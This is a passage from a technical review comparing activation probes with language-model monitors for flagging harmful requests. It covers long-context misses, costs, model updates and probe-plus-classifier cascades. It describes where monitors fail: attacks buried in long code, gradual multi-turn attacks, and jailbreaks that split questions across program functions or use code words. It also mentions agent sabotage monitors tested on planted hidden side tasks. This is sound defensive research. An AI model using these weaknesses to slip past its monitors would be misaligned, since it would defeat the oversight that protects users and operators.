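| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 27.41% | 14.75% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
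| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% | 21.93% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack, and the attention probe did only a little better. In these results, the attention probe's errors on long inputs were all missed attacks, as the calculation with w would suggest. It flagged no harmless long input, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

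When switched to MultiMax, the attention probe caught every long attack but flagged 43.97% of the harmless long inputs. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of them. This is probably partly because the researchers chose the thresholds on validation data without long inputs. The highest of a million scores tends to be higher than the highest of a thousand, so a threshold that suits short texts will be too low for long ones. An operator could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but the researchers used the same one for all lengths.

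The moving average also raised many false alarms here. Cunningham and colleagues had applied the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging, so a single token could add at most 0.5 to the average. Kramár and colleagues averaged the raw scores, which have no upper limit, so one extreme token could be enough to trigger a flag.

The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash, but flagged slightly more harmless long inputs. The percentages fit a test of 231 long attacks, in which the probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14. That difference is weak evidence for ranking the probe above Flash, but the gap between Flash-Lite and each of the other two is far too large to be chance.

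The test suits the windowed rules because each attack is a short request surrounded by harmless code. It may also be unfair to the language models, because the probes used pooling rules designed for long inputs, while each Gemini model had to judge the whole input at once. Splitting the input into parts might have helped Flash-Lite a lot.

### Does the probe beat Flash overall?

Kramár and colleagues write that the rolling probe with MultiMax pooling outperforms all the language models, but their table gives it an overall error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. The probe they selected has an error of 2.64%. The latest version of the paper still has both the claim and the table. In the introduction they claim only that their best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the numbers better.

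The stronger claim may come from an earlier draft, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the earlier weights, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, Pro's was 0.94% and Flash's was 1.32%. The researchers changed these weights because they led to very high miss rates. The selected probe, for example, missed 9.96% of long attacks and 39.38% of multi-turn attacks.

So which method does better depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The probes also have an advantage under either weighting of these errors, because the researchers adjust each probe's threshold to suit the weighting, while a prompted model's verdicts stay the same. Changing the prompt could shift the model's balance between the two errors, since on short texts the eight alternative prompts mostly traded missed attacks for false alarms at a steady rate.

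The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. A probe's error bar shows how much its result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and again picked the best, while a language model's shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test examples. The limited number of examples makes the probes' results uncertain too, but their error bars leave this out. The data therefore support calling the best probes about as accurate as Flash. Combining the two did better than using either alone.

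The ranking among the probes is clearer. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole selection process, the selected probe beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time and both linear probes every time. It beat the design from the automated search 51% of the time, which is about chance.

Luck in training also mattered. One of the 100 ordinary attention probes had an overall test error of 1.8%, lower than Flash's, but the one chosen using the validation data had an error of 3.5%. Validation data without long inputs can't show which probes handle them well, so even an operator who trains only on short texts should probably keep some long ones for choosing between probes.

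### Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can also begin with innocent questions and reveal the goal gradually. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, about twice as many as Flash, but it flagged fewer of the harmless conversations. Those conversations were much harder to classify than ordinary traffic because they were about cybersecurity and resembled the attacks. There were also few of them. The reported percentages are consistent with 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12.

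The probes saw only 41 attacks that build up slowly, and this shortage of training data is a more likely reason for missing them than the narrow ten-token window. Each token's activations already contain information from earlier turns, and the attention probe, which pools over the whole conversation, missed even more of these attacks than the ten-token probe did. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, so it was mostly detecting the subject of cybersecurity.

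### Training on long texts or searching for a better design

The most direct remedy is to train the probe on long inputs. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had the lowest overall error of any probe, at 2.38%. Training it cost 22 times as much as training on short texts.

The main difficulty is storage. If a model has 8,192 activations per token at each layer and each takes two bytes, one layer's activations for a million-token text take up about 16 gigabytes. The full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out during training. A 22-fold increase in a small training cost may be acceptable for a company that trains one probe and uses it for months, but it's a bigger obstacle for researchers who want to compare thousands of designs.

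Kramár and colleagues did compare thousands, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. They started it with an ordinary attention probe, and it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. An early one was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, which AlphaEvolve had found without seeing MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature over the whole input:

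final score = a · maxₜ gₜ − b · minₜ gₜ

Here gₜ is a list of learned features for token t, and a and b are lists of learned weights. The lowest values add information that MultiMax does not use.

The search closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one on the measure it was optimising. The improvement on the final tests was smaller, from 3.53% to 2.53%. The researchers think some of the apparent progress came from random variation between training runs.

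The researchers trained this design on short texts, but the search that produced it used some long inputs to select which designs to keep, so it did not learn about long inputs purely from short ones.

The special pooling rules also add little when inputs are short. On nine public classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, the same as the design found by the search, while MultiMax probes scored 0.979. An operator whose inputs all resemble the training data can use ordinary attention pooling.

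### Guard models also miss buried harm

Fine-tuned classifiers have the same weakness. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of safety filters by hiding harmful passages in Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful texts that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard-7B's rate fell from 86% to almost zero. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B held up best, with its rate falling from 84% to 69%. The filters still recognised harmless texts about as well as before.

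To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, whereas it fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmful passage being a small part of the text. In six of the models, the final token's attention to the harmful passage shrank by a factor of 3 to 5, much as it does in an attention probe.

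On the main test, the average F1 of six filters fell from 83% to 40% as the texts grew longer. When each text was split into chunks of 64 to 512 words, and the whole text was flagged if any chunk looked harmful, the average fell only from 85% to 79%. The researchers chose the chunk size separately for each filter and text length.

This works like taking the maximum of a probe's token scores and has the same drawback. A text of 32,768 words makes 128 chunks of 256 words. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and the errors are independent, it flags 72% of harmless texts of that length. Such errors were less likely in the main test than they would be in practice, because Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia passage that a group of safety filters flagged as harmful. Still, splitting texts into chunks also raised average F1 by 12 to 24 points when the filler was code, real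 conversations or Chinese text.

Another method takes less compute. It sharpens the attention of the few parts of each model that respond most to harmful passages, by dividing their attention scores by a number τ below 1 before the exponential that turns scores into weights. If one token has 30 times the weight of another, setting τ to 0.5 raises the ratio to 30² = 900. Across five tests, this improved the filters' results by about 13 points on average, compared with 22 for splitting the input into chunks.

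### When the activations themselves change

Pooling can't correct every effect of length, because a token's activations also depend on how much text comes before it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined a detector that compares the last token's activations with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless short examples, then classifies the text using the labels of the most similar ones. For harmful content, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens but 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000, which is close to guessing.

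On the same long texts, a simple baseline did much better: a small text-comparison model given only the first 256 tokens scored about 0.76 to 0.81. The harmful subject was present throughout most of these texts, so the beginning was usually enough. The activation-based detector's failure therefore can't be explained by the harmful content being hard to find.

Ronchetti blames much of the failure on the short examples, because the activations of long texts differ from those of short ones even when the content is similar. Using longer examples for longer texts raised the AUROC to 0.722. Checking the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828. A probe trained only on short texts could have the same problem, but Google's rolling probe succeeded at 900,000 tokens, so the difference in activations doesn't always ruin a probe.

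These remedies worked less well for judging whether an answer agreed with a source document. On documents of more than 1,000 tokens, longer examples brought the AUROC to only 0.607. A false answer may look normal until the reader compares it with a sentence far away, so searching for a suspicious passage isn't enough.

The choice of pooling rule matters less when the evidence is spread out. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements on answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. All four methods that combined many tokens beat the three that read a single fixed position. Max pooling was clearly better than mean pooling on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the two tied on answers from Llama-3.3-70B. An answer counted as false only if at least a tenth of its checked names and other entities lacked support, so mean pooling had more evidence to average than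 it would in a text with one buried request.

### Long agent transcripts

An agent's transcript can be long even if each of its actions is short. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors on simulated agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. As the sessions grew longer, five models performed about the same or better, but Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points. Both had been nearly perfect on short sessions, so an operator can't tell from tests on short sessions whether a monitor will work on long ones.

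Some probes for agents still use the simplest remedy, which is to take the maximum score over all tokens. *AgentDecept* (2026) does this for every token that the agent writes in a session, so each extra action raises the risk of a falsely high session score.

Hollinsworth and colleagues apply their sabotage probes only to the follow-up question after each step and the answer to it, instead of pooling over the transcript. The question and answer stay about the same length however long the session is.

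This didn't remove the effect of length. The general question used on SHADE-Arena led to false alarms on the long BashArena sessions, so the researchers asked about "actions towards a hidden side task" instead. That wording describes the kind of misconduct they had planted. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect would have to use a broader question and might get worse results.

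The researchers' 1% false positive rate also applies to each step. If errors were independent, a monitor with that rate would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless 100-step sessions. A monitor that interrupts agents therefore needs a threshold based on whole sessions.

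## How much cheaper is a probe?

A probe needs thousands to millions of times less arithmetic per token than a second language model used as a monitor. But the most it can save is the cost of running that second model, which may be a small share of the system's total cost. The operator also has to pay for labels, engineering and repairs to the probe when the monitored model changes. At low volumes, these can cost more than the probe saves.

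### Counting the operations

Each weight in a linear probe takes two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A language model needs roughly the same two operations for each of its parameters. For a probe that reads L layers with d activations each, and a second model with N parameters, the costs are about

probe: 2Ld operations per token

second model: 2N operations per token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs about 377,000 operations (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations, about 21,000 times as many.

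Those dimensions are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer, the figures McKenzie and colleagues use. The linear probe Oldfield and colleagues trained on one layer of this model had 5,377 parameters, consistent with one weight per activation plus a bias. With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the ratio falls to 12,000, so the probe's computation is still negligible.

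### Why published savings differ a hundredfold

McKenzie and colleagues say their probes use about a millionth of the compute of language models with similar accuracy. The table applies their formulas to different monitors for Llama-3.3-70B, the model they probed.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Multiple of one-layer probe | Multiple of all-layer probe | Share of Llama's own computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
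| Linear probe, one layer | 16,384 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe, all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 80 | 1 | 0.0009% |
| 1-billion-parameter model | 2 billion | 122,000 | 1,500 | 1.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 16 billion | 977,000 | 12,000 | 11% |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 140 billion | 8.5 million | 107,000 | 100% |

The million-fold figure compares a one-layer probe with a model of 8 billion parameters. It slightly overstates the difference in computation for the attention probe. McKenzie and colleagues count 16,384 operations for this probe, but it computes two weighted sums per token, so their own counting rule gives 32,768, which halves the ratio.

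Reading every layer takes 80 times as much compute here, but the extra accuracy may justify this. In Anthropic's tests, about 1.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Kramár and colleagues report a saving of over 10,000-fold with a probe that reads only one layer. Their probe first passes each activation through a small neural network 100 units wide, so it uses about 100 times as much compute as a linear probe. They count the language models' costs as API expenses and treat reasoning tokens as free, which understates the saving.

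These ratios assume that both monitors process the same tokens. If a user sends a 1,700-token prompt and gets a 300-token reply, a probe that monitors only the reply scores 300 tokens. A second model has to process the prompt, the reply and 200 tokens of instructions, which total 2,200 tokens, so a ratio of 12,000 per token becomes 88,000 for the exchange.

Long texts widen the gap further because a language model compares each token with the earlier ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, McKenzie and colleagues put the total cost of a text of S tokens at

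1.6 × 10¹⁰ × S + 262,144 × S²

The second term is negligible at the lengths tested, but it equals the first at about 61,000 tokens. A probe uses the same amount of compute per token however long the text is.

The most important assumption is that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute, which holds only if the operator already runs the monitored model. Running Llama-3.3-70B just to probe layer 31 of 80 would take about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs.

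### The most a probe can save

If the operator of Llama-3.3-70B replaces an 8-billion-parameter monitor with a probe, total computation falls by about 10%. The saving is almost the same whether the probe uses 12,000 or 1,000,000 times less computation than the monitor, because either way the probe uses close to none. Replacing a 1-billion-parameter monitor saves only 1.4%.

A probe could save the most when the monitor it replaces is about as large as the model being monitored. Kramár and colleagues note that such a monitor could double the cost of the service. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which were smaller than the model they protected, added 23% to its computation.

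### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A probe that needs little arithmetic can still cause delays if the serving program has to stop and copy activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this delay on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. The copies took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text. Gao didn't time the probe itself, and a large service handles far more than eight requests at once.

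If a second model must approve a prompt before the reply starts, the user waits while that model processes the prompt. A probe's score is ready almost as soon as the monitored model has processed the prompt.

The difference is smaller once the reply has begun. Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers cache the earlier text and check the reply in small batches of tokens as the main model writes it. Like probes, they can therefore stop a reply partway, but they need their own computing capacity and may detect a problem a few tokens late.

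A probe that scores unfinished replies needs suitable training. The labels usually describe whole exchanges, and two exchanges can share a harmless opening even if only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's score toward 0.5 throughout the shared opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this by giving the penalty at each token t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

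where zₜ is the average score of the last 16 tokens. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm is expensive. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average, so the system has to remember only one number between tokens.

### What the ratio leaves out

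Building a probe costs little in computing. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their whole project, including failed experiments and the language models they used for comparison. Training a probe on saved activations took up to two hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took about two hours on a faster one. A probe is therefore cheaper than a fine-tuned classifier mostly because it costs less to run.

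Saved activations take far more space than text. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for 8,000 messages of 99 tokens need about 13 gigabytes, and all 80 layers need about a terabyte. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of data and activations for less than $10 a month. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations for one-layer probes, but Anthropic's team recomputes them during training because its probes use every layer. Long training texts require much more storage or recomputation.

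Labelling a probe's training examples can cost more than computing. Google's examples included attacks that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the operator also has to decide in advance what to look for. A probe therefore needs new examples for each new kind of harm, while a prompted monitor may need only an edited sentence in its prompt.

Setting a reliable threshold also takes data. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among m harmless examples. The true false positive rate exceeds a limit α only if all m examples happen to score below the top α of harmless traffic, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below 5%, the operator needs

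m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

That requires 59 independent examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's tests, on agents using a website, had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit. A language model that returns a score needs the same data.

The cost of engineering is harder to estimate. Kramár and colleagues credit 15 people with work on adding probes to Gemini's production systems. They don't report how long the work took, but even a few months of a team that size would cost far more than training a probe.

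### When the monitored model changes

Updating the monitored model can make a probe less accurate or change how often it raises an alarm, because the probe's weights depend on that model's activations. The update doesn't change how a prompted monitor processes a given text.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models, and retested the probes without retraining them. The study covered four monitoring tasks and 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training run. Quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the probes' performance. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the quantization method, and it never dropped below 0.70.

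Fine-tuning did much more damage. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases and ended below 0.70 in about 14%. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data had large drops, compared with 36% of those for harmful prompts and 8% of those for separating unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal data, which may partly explain the 57%.

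The updated models usually still contained the information, but in a different form. When Duan retrained probes on these models, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An operator that has kept its labelled texts can therefore run them through the new model and train a new probe without collecting more labels.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, then fits a matrix A that converts the new activations x into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then computes w·(Ax) + b. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered just half of the lost performance or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

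A probe can also fail while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose scores for harmless texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, the ranking doesn't change, but the probe now flags 9% of harmless texts.

Shire and Kim found this problem in publicly released models (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 2026). They set probe thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and kept them fixed through 16 model updates, some of which they tested on two datasets. In the first group of updates, mostly changes from a base model to its chat version, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

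The second group is closer to what an operator would face, because nearly all of its updates started from models already trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell sharply in a third. The third, the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, is the most worrying because the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%, and an operator who saw fewer alarms might have thought that misuse had declined.

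The two studies differ on how much AUROC falls. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe and averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token. The updates also differed, so an operator can't assume either result will apply to its own probe.

Resetting the threshold takes little compute. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them, which brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first group. Converting the activations with a matrix, as Duan did, often left the rate well off target. An operator should therefore check both the ranking and the threshold after every update, but needs to retrain only if the ranking check fails.

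### When the saving matters

An operator can compare a probe with a second model by estimating

yearly saving = n × c − F − u × r − H × Δ × V

Here n is the number of conversations per year, c is the second model's cost per conversation, F is the yearly cost of labels and engineering, u is the number of model updates and r is the cost of checking the probe after each one. The last term covers missed cases: H is the number of harmful conversations, Δ is how much lower the probe's true positive rate is, and V is the cost of one missed case.

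Suppose the second model costs $0.0005 per conversation, the probe's labels and engineering cost $200,000 a year, and the probe needs six updates a year at $5,000 each. If the two monitors are equally accurate, the probe breaks even at about 1.3 million conversations a day. A smaller service would save money by using the second model. At 10 million conversations a day, the probe saves about $1.6 million a year. If the main model costs $0.01 per conversation, that saving is less than 5% of the cost of running it.

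False alarms can cost more than the monitor. At 10 million conversations a day, a 1% false positive rate produces about 100,000 false alarms. If each one costs 10 cents to check, that comes to $10,000 a day, twice the cost of running the second model. Gao didn't measure the cost of reviewing alarms or blocking harmless actions, and comparing operations per token also leaves it out.

Missed cases can matter even more. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 12 percentage points fewer high-stakes conversations than the best language model. If 100 in every million conversations are harmful, the probe in this example would miss about 44,000 more of them a year at the same gap. The operator would save about $36 per extra missed case, which might be acceptable if the case is spam but not if it is help with a biological weapon.

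## Is it better to use a probe and a language model together?

Using both is usually better. In a cascade, a probe screens everything and passes selected cases to a language model. Cascades have matched or slightly beaten the language model alone for between a half and a hundredth of the cost, partly because the two monitors make different mistakes. In one study, the cascade was no more accurate than the best language model tested, but it cost much less. The main danger is that an attack the probe scores as safe never reaches the language model.

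### What a cascade costs

If the probe costs c₁ per input, the language model costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share f of the inputs, the average cost per input is

total = c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula with illustrative figures, in which a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the monitored model and a large fine-tuned classifier uses 25%. If the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. They count only harmless inputs in f, because harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

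Even a probe that used no compute would lower the total here by only 0.1 percentage points, while passing half as many cases to the language model would lower it by 0.7. It can therefore be worth using a probe that needs more compute, such as one that reads every layer, if it passes on fewer harmless cases.

A small language model can also do the screening, but then the operator has to run it on every input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade whose screening model uses about a third as much compute as the main classifier and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the main classifier on all traffic counts as 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and screening accounts for 77% of that. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the cascade's.

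### Which cases should the probe pass on?

The simplest rule passes on every case above a threshold and treats the rest as harmless. Anthropic uses this rule. Kramár and colleagues at Google pass on only uncertain cases, using two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the verdict is "harmless".
- If the score is between the thresholds, the language model decides.
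- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the verdict is "harmful".

With a single threshold, the language model checks every case the probe flags and can overrule any false alarm. Adding a second, higher threshold removes that check for the probe's most confident alarms. This saves little work in real traffic, where few cases score that high. Suppose 5% of traffic falls between the thresholds and 0.1% above them. Sending the top 0.1% to the language model as well would increase its workload by only 2%. If a flag cuts off a user, the extra check is worth that increase.

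McKenzie and colleagues also pass on uncertain cases, but they choose them by rank. They sort cases by probe score and send the k% closest to the median to the language model. They used the median instead of a score of 0.5 because their probes tended to underestimate the stakes, so 0.5 wasn't where the probe was least certain.

Picking conversations near the median works on their test sets because half the conversations are high-stakes. In a million real conversations with 100 harmful ones, the middle 10% would be ranked from 450,000 to 550,000. A good probe would rank nearly all the harmful ones far above that range, so the language model would mostly check ordinary conversations. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in deployment for a different reason, which is that a high-stakes label would normally trigger further checks instead of being the final verdict.

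A case that reaches the language model has a score from the probe and another from the language model, and the operator can combine them in several ways. The table shows two. The method in the last row averages the scores before applying the sigmoid, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model.

| Merging rule | Probe 0.90, language model 0.20 | Probe 0.60, language model 0.02 |
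|---|---|---|
| Keep only the language model's score | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Weighted average before the sigmoid | 0.64 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four rules flag the first case, but only the maximum flags the second. Averaging before the sigmoid gives more influence to a very confident monitor, because the difference between 0.02 and 0.20 is much larger on that scale. McKenzie and colleagues tried the first three rules, as well as passing on the cases with the highest or lowest scores. Passing on the cases with middle scores and averaging worked most consistently.

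### Savings with open models

In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, a cascade typically matched a language model's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute. For example, running the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain gave the same average AUROC as running it on every case.

Combining the probe with the fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B gave better results than the probe alone, even though the language model was less accurate than the probe. Results were much worse than the probe's when it was combined with the prompted version of the same model. That version had the lowest average AUROC of the prompted models, 0.713, and averaging gave its scores as much weight as the probe's. An operator should therefore check on labelled data that adding the language model improves the result before using the combined scores.

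The cascade also did not beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest monitor in the study. It came close at a fraction of the cost, so it would suit an operator with a limited budget. An operator that can afford to run the 70B model on everything would gain no accuracy from adding the probe.

### A tenfold saving at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues tested several first stages in front of their most compute-intensive classifier, a fully retrained copy of the monitored model. The best were the moving-average probe and the classifier made by retraining only the monitored model's last layer. Either could cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing the system's performance.

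The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe did best when the total budget was below about 5% of the expensive classifier's cost, because it left more of the budget for that classifier. In the study's illustrative figures, the retrained layer costs 4.25% as much as the expensive classifier and the probe costs 0.1%. With a total budget of 5%, the retrained layer could pass on 0.75% of cases to the expensive classifier, while the probe could pass on 4.9%.

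At some settings, the cascade slightly outperformed the more compute-intensive classifier alone, even though the study didn't merge the two scores. A weaker monitor can improve a stronger one by removing some of its false alarms. Suppose the strong classifier alone flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, and a probe passes it 99% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade flags 89.1% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones. The operator can then lower the classifier's threshold to catch more attacks at the original 1% false positive rate.

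This gain disappears if both monitors make the same mistakes. If both confuse chemistry homework with weapons questions, the probe forwards exactly the harmless prompts that the classifier gets wrong. If the probe's threshold is too high, it discards many harmful prompts before the classifier sees them, and the cascade could do worse than the first stage alone.

### Google's search for the best thresholds

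Kramár and colleagues used a prompted Gemini model as the second stage. To choose the two thresholds, their method starts by sending every validation case to the language model, then hands cases back to the probe from both ends of its ranking. Handing back the k lowest-scoring cases changes the total error by

L(k) = Σᵢ (error if the probe calls case i harmless − the language model's error on case i)

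where i runs over those k cases. A similar sum, R, covers the highest-scoring cases, which the probe calls harmful. The two ends don't affect each other, so the total change is L + R. A program can therefore keep handing back whichever cases add the least error per call saved.

In a cascade, the probe decides some cases and the language model decides the rest. The cascade beats the language model alone if, among the cases the probe decides, those where only the probe is right outweigh those where only the language model would have been right.

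An operator can also meet a budget by choosing at random between two settings. Suppose one setting forwards 4% of cases with an error of 2.4%, and another forwards 8% with an error of 2.0%. If a coin toss picks the setting for each case, the system would forward 6% of cases on average, with an expected error of 2.2%.

When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond the best setting, passing on more cases made the results worse. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If every input cost the same, calling Flash on 8% of cases would cost about a twelfth as much as calling it on all of them, so the larger saving must come from passing on fewer or shorter inputs.

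The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers used test results to pick the best share of inputs to pass to the second stage, though they set the thresholds for each share on validation data. Even if the cascade is only as accurate as Flash, it is far cheaper. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget, even though the cost estimates left out Pro's reasoning.

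### Anthropic's production design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic built a cascade to stop jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its previous system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and attackers exploited the separation. Some hid a question by splitting it across the functions of a program and had Claude reassemble it. Others had Claude use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt.

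Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This classifier used 50% more compute than the pair, so the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller one with a probe. The table gives each system's compute relative to the previous generation and the share of production traffic it refused.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals |
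|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and an exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Part of the 40-fold reduction comes from a newer classifier and faster software, which cut compute by a factor of three without any probe or cascade. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

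The probe didn't reduce refusals. Anthropic highlights a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier published version of its classifiers. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old system refused 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The systems ran at different times and some protected different models, so small differences may mean little, but these figures give no reason to expect that adding the probe would reduce false alarms.

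### How the probe and the classifier work together

Anthropic trained its all-layer probe with the weighted loss described earlier, which averages scores over 16 tokens and gives more weight to positions with high scores. If a harmful exchange has average scores of −3, −3 and 3 at three positions, the weighted loss is 0.06, while an ordinary average of the three penalties would be 2.05. For a harmless exchange with the same scores, the weighted loss is 3.03 and the ordinary average would be 1.05.

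The averaging and the weights each reduced the share of successful attacks when tested separately, and using both worked best. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far, which is harder to train with because only one position at a time affects the weights. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve results.

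In production, the probe scores each exchange while Claude writes the reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores before applying the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Refusal depends on the combined score, so neither monitor automatically overrides the other. If the threshold for refusal is zero and the probe's score is 2, a classifier score of −2 gives a combined score of 0.2, which leads to a refusal, while a classifier score of −3 gives −0.25, which doesn't.

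Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which evaluates real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe passed on would have produced about 110 times as many refusals, so the classifier is essential for keeping false alarms low.

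### Do the two monitors make different mistakes?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also tested ensembles, which run both monitors on every case and combine their scores. The test data were about 7,000 saved exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information from Claude. None of these people's attempts had been in the training data. The researchers set each monitor or ensemble to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

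The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding a smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only a little, even though it cost more than adding the probe. In a cascade, the probe and the Haiku classifier beat the Haiku classifier alone at about a hundredth of its cost, which implies that the probe sent only about 1% of cases on to the Haiku classifier. At the 5.5% measured in production, the cascade would cost about one-eighteenth as much as the Haiku classifier alone.

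The researchers chose each ensemble's weights on the same test data they used to evaluate it, so the results are somewhat too favourable. But equal weights did almost as well for the ensemble of the probe and the Haiku classifier, so choosing the weights this way probably explains little of that ensemble's improvement.

To find out why the probe helped more, the researchers compared how the monitors ranked the attacks. They used the Spearman rank correlation. If no scores are tied, it is

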